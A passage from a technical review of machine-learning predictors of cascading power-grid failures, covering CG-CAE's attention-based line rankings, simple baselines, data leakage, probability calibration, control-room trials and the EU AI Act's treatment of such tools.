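h̃(t) is a candidate for the new description, and z is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each entry in the list. Where z is near 0 the model keeps the old value, and where z is near 1 it takes the new one. The model runs one step fewer than the number of rounds in the cascade, with the same weights each time. A cascade of 16 rounds therefore takes 15 steps.

The model is trained to reproduce the round in which each line failed, which it also receives as input. Its F1 score is 1.00 on every grid, whether or not it was trained on that grid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this score is to be expected, and they use the attention weights instead of the predictions.

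For each cascade, they add up the attention directed at a line over all steps. At step t, they count only the attention from lines within t connections of a trigger, because information about the trigger has not yet reached the others. They then average the totals over many cascades, weighting each cascade by the number of lines that failed after the trigger. If a line's total is 2 in a cascade with 30 further failures and 1 in a cascade with 10, its score is (30 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 40 = 1.75.

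The grids come from PyPSA-EUR, a set of approximate models of European networks. Zhou and colleagues trained CG-CAE on the 2013 versions of Portugal, Germany and France. They used up to 30,000 simulated cascades from each, with extra copies of the rare long ones. They then tested it without retraining on the 2019 versions of those countries, and on Switzerland, Great Britain and Spain, which share no lines with the training grids. The test grids have between 156 and 1,459 lines. A linear simulator produced all the cascades.

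The two baselines use the grid's structure and electrical properties but no cascades. Electric betweenness measures how much of the power flow passes through a line when every bus supplies the same amount. The other baseline is a version of PageRank, a search-engine ranking method, weighted by how much each line's outage adds to the load on the others. In the table, CG-CAE's rankings are based on 100 cascades per grid. Vulnerability comes from 1,000 separate cascades per grid and appears to be the share of them in which a line failed.

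| Measure | CG-CAE | Electric betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the top-ranked 10% of lines, six-grid average | 0.441 | 0.215 | 0.185 |
| The same for Great Britain, failures up to round 8 | 0.118 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| The same for Great Britain, failures after round 8 | 0.262 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Average position of the most vulnerable lines in the ranking | 36.1% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

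About 10% of lines failed in an average test cascade, so a random choice of lines would score roughly 0.10 in the first row. The lines CG-CAE chose failed more than four times as often as randomly chosen lines would, and twice as often as those chosen by the better baseline. On the British grid, almost all of its advantage came from lines that fail late in a cascade. Results for the smallest grids are less certain, because the top 1% of Portugal's lines is only one or two.

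The results in the last row are less impressive. A random order would give the most vulnerable lines an average position of 50%, so the two baselines did about as well as chance over the whole ranking. CG-CAE did better, but a perfect ranking would score 25% or less.

The study also lacks an obvious baseline, a count of how often each line failed in the same 100 cascades. A line that fails in 44% of cascades would fail in about 44 of them, give or take five. If vulnerability is the share of cascades in which a line fails, this count estimates it directly, without a neural network. CG-CAE's lead over two methods that use no cascades therefore does not show that its attention weights improve on a simple count.

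CG-CAE is zero-shot only in the sense that it needs no retraining for a new grid. Someone still has to simulate cascades on that grid, and the model's rankings stabilize after about 30 of them. Because the input includes when each line failed, the model cannot forecast a cascade that has not happened yet, but it could help a grid owner choose lines to inspect or upgrade.

CG-CAE may be easier to test on real outages than most predictors, because outage logs record which lines failed and in what order. In BPA's log, about 870 cascades went beyond the first generation. A researcher could rank the lines using the first seven years of the log and check the ranking against the next seven, with a count of each line's failures as the baseline.

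### Leakage and simple baselines

Data leakage occurs when a model benefits in a test from information it would not have in use. This can happen when the training and test data contain nearly identical cases. If the corridor carries 240 MW in a training case and 241 MW in a test case, a model can succeed by copying the answer from the most similar training case. Sevak and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping all cases from one operating point in the same part of the data.

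Inputs can also leak information from the future. Biswas and Naeini give their language model the step at which the grid first splits, but only if the split happened within the observed steps. Otherwise, the input marks the value as unavailable. Without this precaution, a model predicting from the first four steps could learn that the grid splits at step 12, and therefore that the cascade will be long.

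Their 118-bus training and test sets may still overlap in a subtler way. They simulated 30,000 cascades, each starting with the loss of two lines, but 186 lines form only 17,205 pairs. At least 12,795 of the cascades must repeat a pair, and a random split would put many pairs in both sets. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines and 84,255 pairs, so repeats there can be much less common. This might help to explain why a random forest matched the hybrid model on the smaller grid but fell well behind on the larger one. The random forest may have relied partly on recognising pairs from its training data. Testing both models only on pairs absent from the training data would show whether it did.

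Simple baselines help to expose such shortcuts. They also show whether a complicated model is worth using, which depends on the task. PI-GN-JODE's lead over its own encoder on PowerGraph's 24-bus data is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the two are practically tied. But its lead over a network without message passing in identifying failed branches on the same grid far exceeds the variation between runs, which was only about 0.01.

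A linear calculation of the flows just after the trigger would be another useful baseline, since Titz and colleagues found it very informative in 2022. A program that returns the outcome of the most similar training case would also be useful. If a new model cannot beat that program, its score may mostly reflect overlap between the training and test data.

### When a predicted 90% means 1%

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often cascades occur. For example, cascades should follow in about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance. The area under the precision-recall curve does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave the area unchanged.

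Enriched training data make the probabilities too high. If the data differ from real conditions only in the number of cascades, a simple correction works:

odds in use = predicted odds × (real odds of a cascade / odds of a cascade in the training data)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose half of the training cases were cascades and the model predicts a 90% chance of a cascade, which is odds of 9. If one real grid state in 1,000 leads to a cascade, the corrected odds are 9/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

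The correction can change the operator's decision. In the corridor, cutting 40 MW of demand in time prevents the loss of 240 MW. If the operator counts only megawatts, the cut is worthwhile when the chance of losing the corridor is above 40/240, or about 17%. The uncorrected prediction of 90% would justify the cut, but the corrected 0.9% would not.

This correction would not be enough for PI-GN-JODE, because its selection rules changed which harmless cases were in the data as well as how many. Its training also makes errors on failed branches count up to 100 times as much as errors on branches that did not fail. With a weight of 100, predicting a failure probability of about 50% minimises the expected penalty for a branch whose true chance of failing is 1%.

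Sevak and colleagues call their alarm thresholds calibrated, meaning that they chose the thresholds with the highest F1 on a validation set. This does not make the probabilities accurate, and the best threshold when 16% of cases are cascades is unlikely to be the best when 0.1% are. Biswas and Naeini use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model with 1,000 labelled cases from the new grid.

### Before a control room relies on a predictor

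An operator can first run a predictor in the background without acting on its predictions. At one prediction every five minutes, the trial would cover 30,000 states in 104 days. Successive states resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 30,000 independent cases, but a trial of several months would still give a fair idea of how often the model raises false alarms. It could not measure recall for large cascades, which occurred only about once a year in BPA's log, so that evidence would have to come mainly from simulations and replays.

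The US Department of Energy is funding related tools through its Genesis Mission. These include AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Arizona State University leads a project to build a scenario-planning tool, described in ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Department officials also credit AI with helping find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, as Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported in November. These aims are much broader than predicting cascades.

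Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's audit of how utilities use AI warned of a "growing dependency". Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes studies in which Saman Zonouz's laboratory fooled AI systems with false data. Zonouz, who helped to plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, argues that the grid must keep operating safely even if an AI tool fails or an attacker takes control of it. For a cascade predictor, this would mean keeping the N-1 rule and automatic protection in force whatever the model predicts. Developers could also test the predictor by deleting or falsifying some input readings and measuring how much its predictions change.

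In the European Union, the legal requirements depend on what the tool does. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly, according to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Under the draft, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. Systems that only inform or optimise do not count as safety components.

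The draft examples for electricity in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* do not settle whether a cascade predictor is high-risk. They class a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown. But they exclude a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre, on the grounds that it does not act by itself and that a wrong warning causes no outage. That reasoning covers false alarms better than missed cascades, because operators who rely on a predictor may check less carefully when it gives no warning.

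Judging by these examples, a model that ranks triggers for planners would probably not be high-risk, while a controller that cuts demand automatically probably would be. A model that warns operators during a cascade could be classified either way.

The Council and Parliament adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 29 May 2026, postponing the high-risk rules for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. Grid companies that retrain their models as the network changes will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant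 design change.

Providers can use official European standards to show that they comply, but most of these do not exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development.
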